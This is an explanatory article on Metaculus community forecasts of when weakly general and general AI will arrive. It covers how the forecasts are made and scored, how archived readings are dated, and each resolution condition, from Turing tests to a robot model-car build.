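# Metaculus forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, 2020 to 2026

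## What Metaculus is and what a forecast of a date means there

Metaculus is a website that collects probability forecasts of future events from the public and combines them into a single forecast. Two of its questions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual tasks. In the weak AGI question, which opened on 18 January 2020, users forecast when developers will first announce a "weakly general" system, a single program that passes a handful of tests within reach of a typical college graduate. In the general AI question, which opened on 23 August 2020, they forecast when developers will first announce a system that meets stricter conditions, including skill with robots.

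Both forecasts have moved to much earlier dates since 2020. The middle estimate for the weak AGI question was 2050 in early 2020, according to *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder. It was 3 September 2027 in a copy of the Metaculus question list from 26 October 2026. The middle estimate for the general AI question was about 50 years away in 2020, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. It was 8 November 2030 in the same copy of the list.

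### The site and its users

Metaculus's FAQ names two founders, the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, adds a third, the data scientist Max Wainwright, and dates the founding to November 2015. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the safety of disruptive technologies, which may help explain why AI is among the site's main subjects. Metaculus has been a public benefit corporation, a business whose charter commits it to stated public aims, since September 2022, when it announced the change (Metaculus, 2022). Its About page lists increasing public access to forecasts as one of those aims. According to the same page, after nine years of forecasting Metaculus had 1,926,071 predictions on 10,357 questions, a little over half of which had resolved.

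Anyone may open an account and forecast. The dates on the AGI questions are therefore the opinion of whoever chose to answer, though they are sometimes mistaken for the opinion of AI researchers. By October 2026, about 1,800 people had answered the weak AGI question and about 1,900 the general AI question. Some may know the field well, and others may have come from election forecasting or epidemiology. Metaculus leaves bots out of the combined forecast by default.

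Metaculus users don't bet money. In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares in an outcome, and the price serves as the probability. Metaculus instead asks users for their probabilities directly and combines them. Users receive scores and leaderboard rankings, and can win yearly medals for accuracy, useful comments or well-written questions. They can win cash in tournaments, which are sets of questions on one theme with a prize pool.

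Any logged-in user can propose a question. Moderators choose among the proposals and edit the wording, especially the resolution criteria, which are the written conditions that determine whether and when the question is settled. Once a question opens, Metaculus hides the combined forecast for a while so that early forecasts do not anchor later ones. Users can then revise their forecasts as often as they like until the closing date, and can also reaffirm or withdraw them. A forecast stays in place until its author revises or withdraws it.

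Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question, and the FAQ compares the resolution criteria to a legal contract. Administrators follow the text of the criteria wherever they can, and it overrides the background section if the two conflict. A question that begins with "when" resolves to the date on which its conditions were met, even if the administrators establish this much later. They can also resolve a question as ambiguous if nobody can tell what happened, or, since April 2023, annul it if the facts are clear but the question failed to provide for them. Neither outcome earns anybody a score. Both could happen to questions written in 2020 about machines that did not yet exist.

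### Drawing and reading a distribution

On a yes-or-no question, the user gives one probability, such as 30%. To forecast a date, the user spreads 100% of probability over a range of dates. This probability distribution appears on the screen as a curve that is highest over the dates the user finds most likely. The user shapes it with sliders and can combine several bell-shaped curves, each with its own weight (up to four according to Metaculus's how-to guide, up to five according to its FAQ).

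A hypothetical forecaster suspects that current methods will lead to AGI soon, but that the wait will be long if they fail. She gives 60% of the weight to a narrow curve centred on 2032, with half of its probability within about two years of the centre. She gives the other 40% to a broad curve centred on 2060, with half of its probability within about nine years of the centre. Her combined forecast gives a 25% chance of AGI by about 2031, 50% by about 2035 and 75% by about 2056.

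Metaculus shows these three dates. The date at 50% is the median, and the dates at 25% and 75% are the lower and upper quartiles. Her median is not at the centre of either curve. It is also rather sensitive to the weights. If she loses some confidence in current methods and shifts 15 points of weight, making the weights 45% and 55%, the median moves seven years later, to about 2042, although neither curve has changed.

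The community prediction, the single forecast that Metaculus computes from all the individual ones with extra weight on the recent ones, reads in the same way. A copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) from 9 August 2025 gives a median of July 2032, with quartiles of 28 November 2027 and December 2041. Spelled out:

| Period | Probability of the first announcement |
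|---|---|
| Up to 28 November 2027 | 25% |
| From then to July 2032 | 25% |
| From then to December 2041 | 25% |
| After December 2041, or never | 25% |

A median of 2032 means a 50% chance that general AI arrives by 2032 and a 50% chance that it arrives later or never, so "Metaculus predicts AGI in 2032" is a poor summary. The distribution is also lopsided, with the 25% of probability just before the median spanning less than five years and the 25% just after it spanning more than nine. The forecasters as a group therefore thought a long delay more plausible than the median alone suggests.

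The scale of the general AI question ends in December 2199, and in the August 2025 copy, 1.4% of the probability falls after that date. That 1.4% covers both AGI arriving later and AGI never arriving, because a date question has no separate answer for "never". If the event has not happened by the last date on the scale, the question resolves as later than that date. This happened with a Metaculus question on when a SpaceX Super Heavy booster would fly, because none had flown by the upper bound of 29 March 2022.

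The share of a forecast that lies beyond the end of the scale can change quickly, so its decimals should not be given much weight. In a July 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the share was 1.5%. In the copy from 31 August 2025 it was 2.3%, an increase of about half within weeks, while the median moved by 13 days. The August share was also higher than that of the question with the stricter conditions in the same month.

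A quartile can fall in the past while a question is still open. In the list from 26 October 2026, the lower quartile of the weak AGI question is 23 September 2026. The question resolves to the day on which a qualifying system was first made public, so a forecaster may well think that such a system is already out and that the ruling will come later. Some of the 25% probability before 23 September may equally come from people who have not looked at their forecast for a while.

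### What the scores reward

A forecasting site needs a scoring rule under which people do best by reporting what they believe. The obvious rule, which scores forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened, rewards exaggeration instead. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows this with a die. Someone who knows that a six has a one in six chance will average 0.72 by reporting 17%, but 0.80 by reporting 5%.

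Metaculus uses the logarithmic score instead, ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability given to the actual outcome. On the same die, the honest 17% averages −0.45 and the exaggerated 5% averages −0.54, so the honest forecast scores better. For dates the formula becomes ln(*f*(*x*)), where *f* is the forecaster's distribution and *x* is the date the event happened, so the score depends on the height of the curve at that date. Metaculus adds a thin uniform layer to every distribution so that no forecaster's loss is unlimited. If the event falls beyond the end of the scale, the forecast is scored like a yes-or-no question about whether it would fall there.

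Two published scores use this formula. The Baseline score compares a forecast with one that treats all outcomes as equally likely, and the Peer score compares it with other people's forecasts on the same question. They replaced an older points system in late 2023.

Metaculus averages a user's score over the whole time between a question's opening and its scheduled close, and if the question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero. Without the zeros, users could game any question that can only resolve early in one direction by forecasting near-certainty at the start and backing off towards the end. The general AI question is due to close in December 2199, so if it resolved in July 2032, it would have been open for about 12 of its 179 years. A forecaster who had been right from the first day would then get roughly a fifteenth of the score that equally good forecasts earn on a question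 that runs to its scheduled close. A user who expects AGI never to arrive can't be confirmed right before the question closes in 2199.

The rule still rewards honest forecasts, since it shrinks good and bad scores alike. But users can gain few points from careful work on these two questions, compared with one that closes next month. They probably keep forecasting more out of curiosity and a wish to have their view on record than for points.

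### How to date a reading

Metaculus shows the history of the two medians in a chart of the community prediction over time on each question page. Programmers can also get the underlying data through an interface that Metaculus launched in February 2023, with combined forecasts on more than 7,000 questions (Metaculus, 2023). A later Metaculus note on changes to the interface lists the community prediction and the number of forecasters among its fields. When users withdraw a forecast, it stays in the record for the period before the withdrawal.

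The second form is copies of the question pages, kept by web archives and search services. A copy shows what a visitor saw at one moment, including the quartiles. If the date of that moment is known, the copy provides a reading, which is a median date tied to a known day. The storage date attached to a copy can be much later than the page it preserves, so a reader who relies on it can assign an old forecast to the wrong year.

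The number of forecasters on the page offers a check, since it grows as people join. Four copies of the general AI question, the one from August 2025 and three others from Metaculus (December 2024), Metaculus (February 2025) and Metaculus (November 2025), line up as follows by storage date:

| Storage date | Forecasters shown | Median date shown |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2024 | 1,437 | 1 January 2032 |
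| 22 February 2025 | 1,499 | 4 April 2030 |
| 9 August 2025 | 1,741 | July 2032 |
| 17 November 2025 | 1,421 | 29 November 2031 |

The last row cannot be right. A question does not lose 320 forecasters in three months, and 1,421 is lower than the count in December 2024. The copied page almost certainly dates from before 22 December 2024, so its median belongs before that date too.

Two stored copies of Metaculus's weak AGI question also show forecasts older than their storage date of 17 November 2025. One shows 1,523 forecasters and a median of 21 October 2027, and the other shows 1,516 forecasters and a median of 12 November 2027. The count had already reached 1,663 in July 2025, so both are from before then. They are therefore not evidence that forecasters moved their estimate about half a year later in autumn 2025, although comparing them with the August 2025 median of 19 April 2027 would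 suggest it.

The title, wording and comment count on a page also help to date it. A copy of Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* stored under a September 2025 date has the weak AGI question's original title and wording, so the page is much older than that date. The forecaster count is less useful on the newest pages because Metaculus now rounds it to figures such as "1.8k", but the comment count is still exact. The weak AGI question had 617 comments in a Metaculus copy from June 2026 and 682 in the list from that October.

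The remaining form of evidence is reports from the time, which supply much of the record for the first years. They need to be checked for internal consistency. According to the summary at the top of The Decoder's article, the weak AGI date moved about 25 years earlier in a single year. The text below it gives October 2042 for the year before and January 2026 for the time of writing, a change of about 17 years. The 25 years is roughly the distance from the 2050 forecast of early 2020. The evidence for the general AI question's starting point is weaker still, because the "50 years away" from 80,000 Hours is a round number given alongside figures for December 2024, more than four years after the question opened.

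## The January 2020 question on weakly general AI

The weak AGI question had a predecessor, *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (2016), which a Metaculus user who goes by Anthony opened in December 2016. It is a yes-or-no question about a two-hour exam in which three expert interviewers put the same questions to a machine and to three graduate students. The students come from physics, mathematics and computer science at one of the 25 leading research universities, and the interviewers choose questions that favour the students. Everyone may use the internet, but nobody may consult another person. *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, a later market on the play-money betting site Manifold, reproduces these rules.

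Most forecasters think a machine will manage this. An October 2024 copy of Anthony's parity question shows a median forecast of 97.5%. The mean was only 83.2%, so a minority must have put the chance far lower. A November 2025 copy shows 96%.

In January 2020 Anthony wanted a definition closer to established benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. According to the original text on Metaculus, he also thought his new definition set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than the exam. That is less clear now. Exams suit language models well, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath Tier 4. The new definition includes a video game from 1984, which may prove harder for AI systems than the exam.

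Anthony said he asked the question because experts disagreed so widely. He cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers saw at least even odds of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth did not expect even odds until 2100 or later. In another survey, the quartiles of the combined forecast ran from 2040 to well past 2100. He hoped that Metaculus users could narrow the range. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an EA Forum post about a forecasting tournament, lists medians near the middle of that range for three other surveys from 2017 to 2019 (2060, 2061 and 2068). But those researchers were forecasting human-level machine intelligence, and Anthony went on to define something much more specific.

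### The author, the title and the edits

Anthony is almost certainly Anthony Aguirre, the Metaculus co-founder, judging by the name and the subject, though the question pages give only the first name.

In the original title, he asked about the first "Artificial General Intelligence system", without "weakly". The new title was in use by January 2023, when another website reposted the question from Metaculus. The most likely reason for the change is that the August 2020 question on general AI, which has stricter conditions, would otherwise have had nearly the same name. Metaculus does not seem to have published an explanation.

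The wording changed as well. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) carries the question's opening date but preserves the text as it stood in March 2023. Set beside the original, it shows these differences:

| Part of the text | Original | March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the title | Artificial General Intelligence system | weakly general AI system |
| Event in the title | "publicly known of" | "publicly announced" |
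| Term that the conditions define | "an artificial general intelligence" | "AI system" |
| Reference to the parity question and the lower bar | present | absent |
| The four conditions | as described below | unchanged |

Forecasts from before and after the renaming therefore concern the same event. However, dates that early news reports called Metaculus's forecast for AGI may have come from the question now labelled "weakly general AI".

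To qualify, a single system has to pass a Turing test, a test of common sense, a mathematics exam and the video game.

### The Turing test

In a Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Anthony required a system that can "reliably" pass one of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots. No program ever won that medal. The organisers of the first contest advertised for judges in a newspaper and chose people with no special expertise in computer science. Even so, they saw no chance that a program would pass the test as Turing had defined it, and they adjusted its structure and scoring, as Shieber recounts in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*.

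The later finals were harder. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reconstructs the format used up to 2018. In each of four rounds, four judges each spent 25 minutes in a text chat with one program and one human, and by the end every program had faced every judge. A program won silver if it fooled half the judges.

That format fits badly with the word "reliably". Suppose a program imitates people so well that the judges can only guess. Each judge then picks the wrong one with probability 1/2, so the program fools at least two of the four with probability 11/16, or about 69%. Even a flawless imitation would miss the silver medal in nearly a third of contests. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* raises the problem of chance but doesn't solve it, and neither does the Metaculus text.

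In 2020 a silver medal looked a long way off. The chatbot Mitsuku had won the bronze medal in 2018, but its transcripts were nowhere near good enough for silver. According to the post, the Turing test is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one, so a judge who finds a weakness can keep probing it. The program must also avoid showing more knowledge than a person would have. Mitsuku's creator, Steve Worswick, observed that a person asked for the population of Norway would say "no idea", and that an exact answer would give a machine away. A judge can also expose a commercial model by asking for something its developers have trained it to refuse.

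The best evidence that a model could now pass comes from a 2025 experiment in which participants took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model told to act human, for the real person 73% of the time. A comment on *AGI When?*, another Manifold market, reports this result and the length of the conversations, which was only five minutes. A Loebner finalist had to talk with each judge for 25 minutes, or 100 minutes in all. Still, according to the 2023 LessWrong post, two minutes with an unpractised judge were usually enough to expose a bot, so the models had clearly improved.

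People still dispute whether language models have passed "the" Turing test. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes people who think the models have passed and are therefore intelligent, people who think they have passed without being intelligent, and people who deny that they have passed. For GPT-6 Astra, AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. A 2026 model that its developer had tuned to pose as a person might well win the Loebner Silver Prize, but nobody has published a test of such a model with the length and format the prize requires.

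The organisers last held the Loebner Prize in 2019, without judges, and then discontinued it. In September 2021 a user posted the question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) on Metaculus, and administrators resolved it as ambiguous within five weeks. The weak AGI question doesn't depend on the prize continuing, because Anthony asked for a test "of the type" that would win the medal. Metaculus had a separate question on such a test, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, with 791 forecasters and a community prediction of 60%. In December 2024 it was closed to forecasts and awaiting a ruling.

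### Winograd schemas

A Winograd schema is a sentence containing a pronoun whose meaning can be worked out only with common sense. In "the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a program has to behave as if it knew something about trophies and suitcases.

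Anthony required a score of 90% on a robust set of such problems and named Winogrande, a large collection whose makers tried to remove statistical clues that give the answer away. Each problem has two possible answers, so a program that can solve a share *k* of the problems and answers the rest at random will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 on average. It must therefore solve 80% of them to average 90%.

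Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, credited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with meeting this condition, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). That is probably too early, because in OpenAI's own results GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original schemas and less than 80% on Winogrande. GPT-4 was still a little short of 90% on Winogrande in 2023. Models have improved a great deal since then, and hardly anyone who debates the weak AGI question now treats this condition as the obstacle.

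### The SAT

The SAT is an American college entrance exam. Under this condition, a system must reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an exam from about 2015 to 2020. In 2016, that was 600 points out of 800. The system receives only images of the pages, so it has to read diagrams as well as solve the problems. That was a serious obstacle in 2020, when GPT-3 accepted only text.

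The score is no longer in doubt. OpenAI reported 700 points for GPT-4 in March 2023, at about the 89th percentile. (The Blockchain.News summary turns the condition into "75% SAT performance", but a percentile is a rank among students and has nothing to do with getting 75% of the answers right.)

The limit on training data is more troublesome. The system's training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams, though it can include other mathematics problems that are arguably distinct from them. Presumably Anthony wanted to exclude memorised answers. But developers now train their models on huge collections of web text, where old SAT exams are easy to find, and they rarely publish a full list of what they used. A trader on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, also a Manifold market, bet that all current language models had been trained on SAT questions, and doubted that any developer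 would remove them "just to satisfy some Metaculus criteria".

The question's text limits what the system may have trained on and calls for an exam from about 2015 to 2020. An exam written after the model's training would therefore not qualify, though it would show whether the model can solve unseen problems. Read literally, the text may exclude every leading model, including those that would get full marks. A related Metaculus question, *Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT*, was also closed and awaiting a ruling in December 2024, with a community prediction of 70%.

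### Montezuma's Revenge

In this Atari game, the player guides an explorer through an underground pyramid, past skulls, snakes and pits, and collects keys that open doors. The system must learn to explore all 24 rooms using only the picture on the screen and the standard controls, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

The game was notorious among researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The player earns the first points by picking up a key, and has to climb ladders, time a jump and avoid a skull in the right order to reach it. A program that starts by pressing buttons at random almost never gets that far, so it has no reward to learn from. DeepMind presented a program in 2015 that beat human players at many Atari games but scored zero in this one.

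The time limit makes the task even harder. An Atari console draws 60 frames a second, so 100 hours amount to 21.6 million frames. Researchers usually gave their programs 200 million frames per game, about nine times as many. Later programs explored the whole level, but they used far more play than Anthony allowed.

A language model that can process images may have already learned what a key is for, and can form a plan without first finding a reward by chance. It then has difficulty carrying out the plan with precisely timed movements. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) describes tests of such models on Atari games with this exploration problem and analyses how they failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in the same year, but this is limited evidence of skill at these Atari games, because it took 406 hours and Pokémon mostly waits for the player's next move.

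Results from 2026 are more encouraging. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments without written instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software of ARC Prize, which created the benchmark. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. According to AGI Society, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The model can evidently explore and work out rules. But those environments are turn-based, while Montezuma's Revenge keeps running as the model thinks. A published run through all 24 rooms within the time limit would settle the matter, but none seems to exist for a general-purpose model.

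### One system, three judges and a date in the past

All four results have to come from a "single unified software system". Anthony wanted to exclude a bundle of specialised programs behind a shared interface. He wrote that the system should, for example, be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or report its progress and identify objects while it plays the game.

A current model that reads images and answers in words could plausibly do this. The harder case is a model that writes a small game-playing program, trains it on Montezuma's Revenge and lets it play. Judges might disagree about whether the model played the game using a tool, as people do, or whether only the program played it.

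If people contest whether a system qualifies, the author and two AI experts decide by majority vote. He chooses both experts "in good faith". This gives him unusual influence over a question that so many people have answered, although the two experts can outvote him.

The tests also don't have to be carried out in public. A "confident credible statement" by the developers that an existing system can meet the conditions is enough. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither man named a definition or a test, so neither statement qualifies. A statement from OpenAI about these four conditions would carry more weight with the panel than general claims about AGI.

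The question resolves to the first day on which the system "and its capabilities" were publicly described. Suppose a developer announces a model on 3 March 2027, and an outside team shows on 20 November that the model can explore all 24 rooms of the video game. The question would resolve to 3 March if the panel thinks the announcement described the model's capabilities well enough, or to 20 November if it counts the game as a capability that nobody had described before. The text supports either reading, so a forecaster who thinks a qualifying model is already public has to predict which one the panel would choose.

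### Whether a qualifying system already exists

Since GPT-4, people have argued that the existing technology is sufficient and that only the effort to build the system is missing. In the comments on *Is weakly general AI already possible*, one reader reasoned that if OpenAI could already build such a system, most of the remaining uncertainty was about when the company would find it worthwhile. There is no prize for doing so, and a laboratory gains little from teaching its best model to play a 1984 video game or to pretend not to know about Norway.

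Mollick made the most quoted version of the case in February 2026, when he wrote that systems had met three of the four conditions and only the Atari game remained. He repeated it in March, citing Stefan Schubert, according to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. Anthony asked for one system rather than three, but a newer model can generally do what its predecessors did. The greater weakness is that Mollick's list omits the length of the Turing test and the limit on SAT exams.

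Sceptics have mostly relied on those qualifications. Other readers of the same discussion replied that GPT-4 could not win a silver medal, and one thought a judge could expose it by proposing a board game. The LessWrong post on the Loebner Prize disputed the community prediction, which in May 2023 gave a 25% chance of a qualifying system by July 2024. Its author found it hard to imagine how that could happen, and no system had qualified by then. On Manifold, traders disagreed about which conditions remained. One claimed that systems had met every condition except the Turing test and unification, and another objected that nobody had solved Montezuma's Revenge to the required degree.

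The person who created that market planned to follow the opinion of industry experts instead of the strict Metaculus text. He more or less expected to see weak AGI by the end of 2025, but he bet against it because he doubted that the experts would recognise it.

By autumn 2026 the sceptics' argument that AI lacked the required abilities had become much weaker than their argument from the question's wording. A developer could arrange a long Turing test and a run through the game, perhaps with a model that is already public. But a demonstration can't satisfy the limit on SAT exams, because it can't change what the model has trained on. Either a developer would have to train a system without the old exams, or the panel would have to decide that the limit was only meant to prevent memorisation and waive it. A forecaster who reads the conditions closely therefore has to estimate the leniency of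 the three judges as well as the progress of AI. The question was still open in late October 2026, and Metaculus lists its closing date as 1 January 2200.

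## The August 2020 question on general AI

Some forecasters soon objected that the weak AGI question's conditions were some way from what people usually mean by AGI. In one online discussion, a forecaster who shared this objection said he was helping Matthew Barnett with a new question, which was then still open for comments. This was very probably the general AI question. Barnett, a forecaster who later worked at the research institute Epoch AI and co-founded the start-up Mechanize, does not seem to have published a long explanation of his conditions, but they are much more demanding than those of the weak AGI question.

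A single system has to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to identify it as a machine, use a robot body to assemble a detailed model car, score 90% on a test of academic and professional subjects, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt. Anthony wanted tasks that a typical college graduate would find easy, but Barnett's question requires only that "at least some humans" can do them.

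Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a betting market that copies the Metaculus conditions, contains an older version of the text. It lists three ways to settle the question, and whichever comes first counts. The first two, a demonstration and a credible statement by the developers, carry over from the weak AGI question. The third is a majority vote by a committee of the question's author and two AI experts. In the weak AGI question, the committee votes only if people contest a claim. Here its vote can settle the question by itself, so the committee could apparently declare that a system qualifies even if nobody has run all four tests.

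### A two-hour Turing test

The judges must be told to ask "interesting and difficult questions" that favour the human participants, and to expose the machine. Everyone can send text, images and audio files, so a judge could ask for a photograph of a participant's kitchen and, half an hour later, another of the same kitchen seen from the window. One demonstration is enough if Metaculus administrators think the test was well designed. The system must pass "reliably", but the question doesn't specify a pass mark or the number of judges.

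Cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the 2025 experiment in which GPT-4.5 so often passed for a person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for five minutes in total, and then had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 students and 158 people from a paid online panel, and they played 1,023 games.

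The prompt mattered a great deal. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games when told to act as an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture, but only 36% when the prompt just explained the test. Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, won 56% with the persona and 38% without it. GPT-4o, without the persona, won 21%, slightly less than the 23% won by ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

A result of 73% looks like more than a pass, but as a trader on *AGI When?* pointed out, the judges would have done better by choosing at random. Reversing their choices would have given the right answer in 73% of games, so they did notice a difference between the person and the machine but drew the wrong conclusion from it. According to Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, most of the judges made small talk, and they tended to take spelling mistakes and gaps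 in knowledge as signs of a person. A persona prompt can make a model show both. Judges who had studied such prompts would presumably look for other signs.

Five minutes is also very short, especially when the judge divides it between two conversations. Jones and Bergen (2026) therefore added a 15-minute version, with 205 new participants and 396 games, to the journal version of the study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which won 59%. The lower figure could reflect the longer chats or the different model. Llama 3.1 is a better guide to the effect of the extra time because it took part in both versions with the same persona. It won 56% each time, so the extra ten minutes do not seem to have helped these judges much.

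*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) removed the time limit and got the opposite result. In 37 games at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, only one judge mistook GPT-4 Turbo for the person. The researchers excluded people with a background in computer science or philosophy, so the judges were not experts, but they took more than five minutes to decide. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier successes. That is possible, but the choice of model probably explains part of the difference. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, and its successor GPT-4o did badly in Jones and Bergen's test even with a five-minute limit.

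An earlier experiment used a simpler format, in which the judge talks to a single partner who is either a person or a machine. Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, found that judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time. Set beside the condition in the general AI question, the experiments look like this:

| Test | Model | Time limit | Judged human |
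|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, one partner | GPT-4 | 5 minutes | 54% |
| Jones and Bergen, two partners | GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| The same | Llama 3.1 with persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| Jones and Bergen, repeat | GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| The same | Llama 3.1 with persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| Temtsin and colleagues, two partners | GPT-4 Turbo | None | 3% |
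| Condition in the general AI question | Any single system | 2 hours | Not specified |

Other researchers have tried to make the judges better. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) describes a format that uses bonus payments and a quiz before the chat to make participants chat for longer and take the task seriously. It also cites a series of ten games in which judges identified ChatGPT-4 nine times, though ten games are too few to support a firm conclusion.

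In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) chose judges who knew the person the machine was imitating. Their system drew on ten years of one researcher's messages and chatted for up to ten minutes with that researcher's friends and colleagues. When it competed with the real person, the judges picked it in 7 of 20 rounds, which is compatible with guessing. However, the organisers set a topic for every conversation to discourage questions about shared memories. An adversarial test would encourage those questions, because they would be a friend's best way to identify the machine.

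Even the 15-minute games lasted only an eighth of the required time, and all the chats were in text. Nobody seems to have published a two-hour test with images and audio, or any comparable test of a leading model from 2026. The condition is therefore still unmet, but the experiments don't show that current models would fail such a test.

### What forecasters expect of a hard Turing test

Two narrower Metaculus questions, both by Barnett, cover only this condition and not the other three. The older one concerns the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2002 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, each of three judges interviews the computer and three people for two hours each, and the computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human.

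Barnett (2020) opened the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* in May 2020. The community prediction was about 88% when a Manifold user created the *AGI When?* market, sometime before March 2025. In an October 2025 copy of the question, it was 85%, with 525 forecasters.

In July 2022, Barnett added Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), which he believed defined AGI more clearly and thoroughly. In the wording he announced, the conversation lasts at least two hours, and all the judges and human participants are experts on contemporary AI and its typical failures. The machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants, or one person in a group of five. Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI?* instead describes the human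 participants as science PhDs and the judges as AI PhDs, and calls the test probably stricter than the one in the bet.

The median date for this test has moved later:

| Copy or report | Median date | Quartiles | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AGI When?*, before March 2025 | July 2028 | not given | not given |
| Metaculus, February 2025 | 4 December 2028 | 23 May 2026 and 19 August 2033 | 171 |
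| Metaculus, October 2025 | 10 May 2029 | 9 November 2026 and October 2033 | 175 |

Jones and Bergen published the 73% result between the dates in the last two rows, but this group evidently did not conclude from it that the hard version was near. Between February and October 2025, the expected wait fell only about three months, from 46 months to 43, although eight months had passed. Only four people had joined in that time, so some of the forecasts may have been old.

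In October 2025, forecasters gave 85% to a pass before 2030 in the bet, but little more than 50% to a pass by then in Barnett's later test. The later test's stricter choice of judges explains some of the gap. Another reason is that a pass requires someone to hold a test. Traders on *AGI When?* understood Long Bets, which hosts the bet, to be committed to holding one by 2029, whereas nobody has to organise Barnett's. The two groups of forecasters also differ, and the larger one may include many people who have not compared the rules.

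In August 2025, the general AI question had a median of July 2032, about three years later than the October median for the Turing test question. Its own Turing condition is less strict because it doesn't require expert judges, so forecasters presumably expected another requirement to delay a qualifying system, most likely the robot requirement.

### The model Ferrari

The robot condition requires "general robotic capabilities", with the example of a 1:8 scale model kit of the Ferrari 312 T4, a 1979 Formula One car. The system must assemble this kit, or an equivalent one, on its own from instructions written for people. A copy of the question page in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, fetched on 15 March 2026, links to the assembly guides of De Agostini, a publisher that sells such kits in instalments.

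Barnett allows "appropriate actuators", so a developer can equip the system with hands designed for small screws. The hard part is completing many delicate steps in a row. If the kit took 300 steps, and the robot had a 99% chance of succeeding at each and could not correct mistakes, it would finish only about 5% of its attempts. To finish half of them, it would have to fail less than once in about 430 steps. A robot that notices and repairs its mistakes could manage with a much higher failure rate, which is one reason researchers care so much about recovery.

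However, the question's text says that one demonstration is sufficient, so a laboratory whose robot finished one kit in twenty could keep trying and publish the attempt that worked. The committee might object that one success in twenty does not amount to general robotic capabilities, but that objection would conflict with the text.

Robots have assembled household objects for years under easier conditions. In 2018, researchers in Singapore had two industrial arms put together the frame of an IKEA chair in about 20 minutes, but the researchers had programmed the order of the steps. In March 2025, Google DeepMind showed a version of its Gemini model controlling robot arms to fold origami and pack a snack into a small bag. This came closer to a general skill because the robot responded to instructions in ordinary language. These tasks were still far shorter than assembling the kit, and no developer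 seems to have shown a robot assembling anything similar from the printed guide.

The single-system requirement matters more here than in the weak AGI question because robots often use one model for planning and another for fast control of the hands. Barnett's text defines a single system in nearly the same words as the weak AGI question, so the committee would have to decide whether a language model that directs a separate control program qualifies.

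### The subject test and the programming problems

The third condition uses MMLU, a multiple-choice test by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues covering 57 subjects, including law, medicine, history and mathematics. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gives 25%. GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that specialists, each answering in their own field, would average about 90%. To meet the condition, a single system must match all of these specialists.

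OpenAI reported a score above 90% on this test for its reasoning model o1 in 2024, and several developers have reported similar results since. Scores have risen little beyond that, partly because some of the official answers are wrong. Researchers who checked a sample of the questions in 2024 estimated that about 6% had errors, so even a model that answered every question correctly would score well below 100%. Developers have largely moved on to harder tests.

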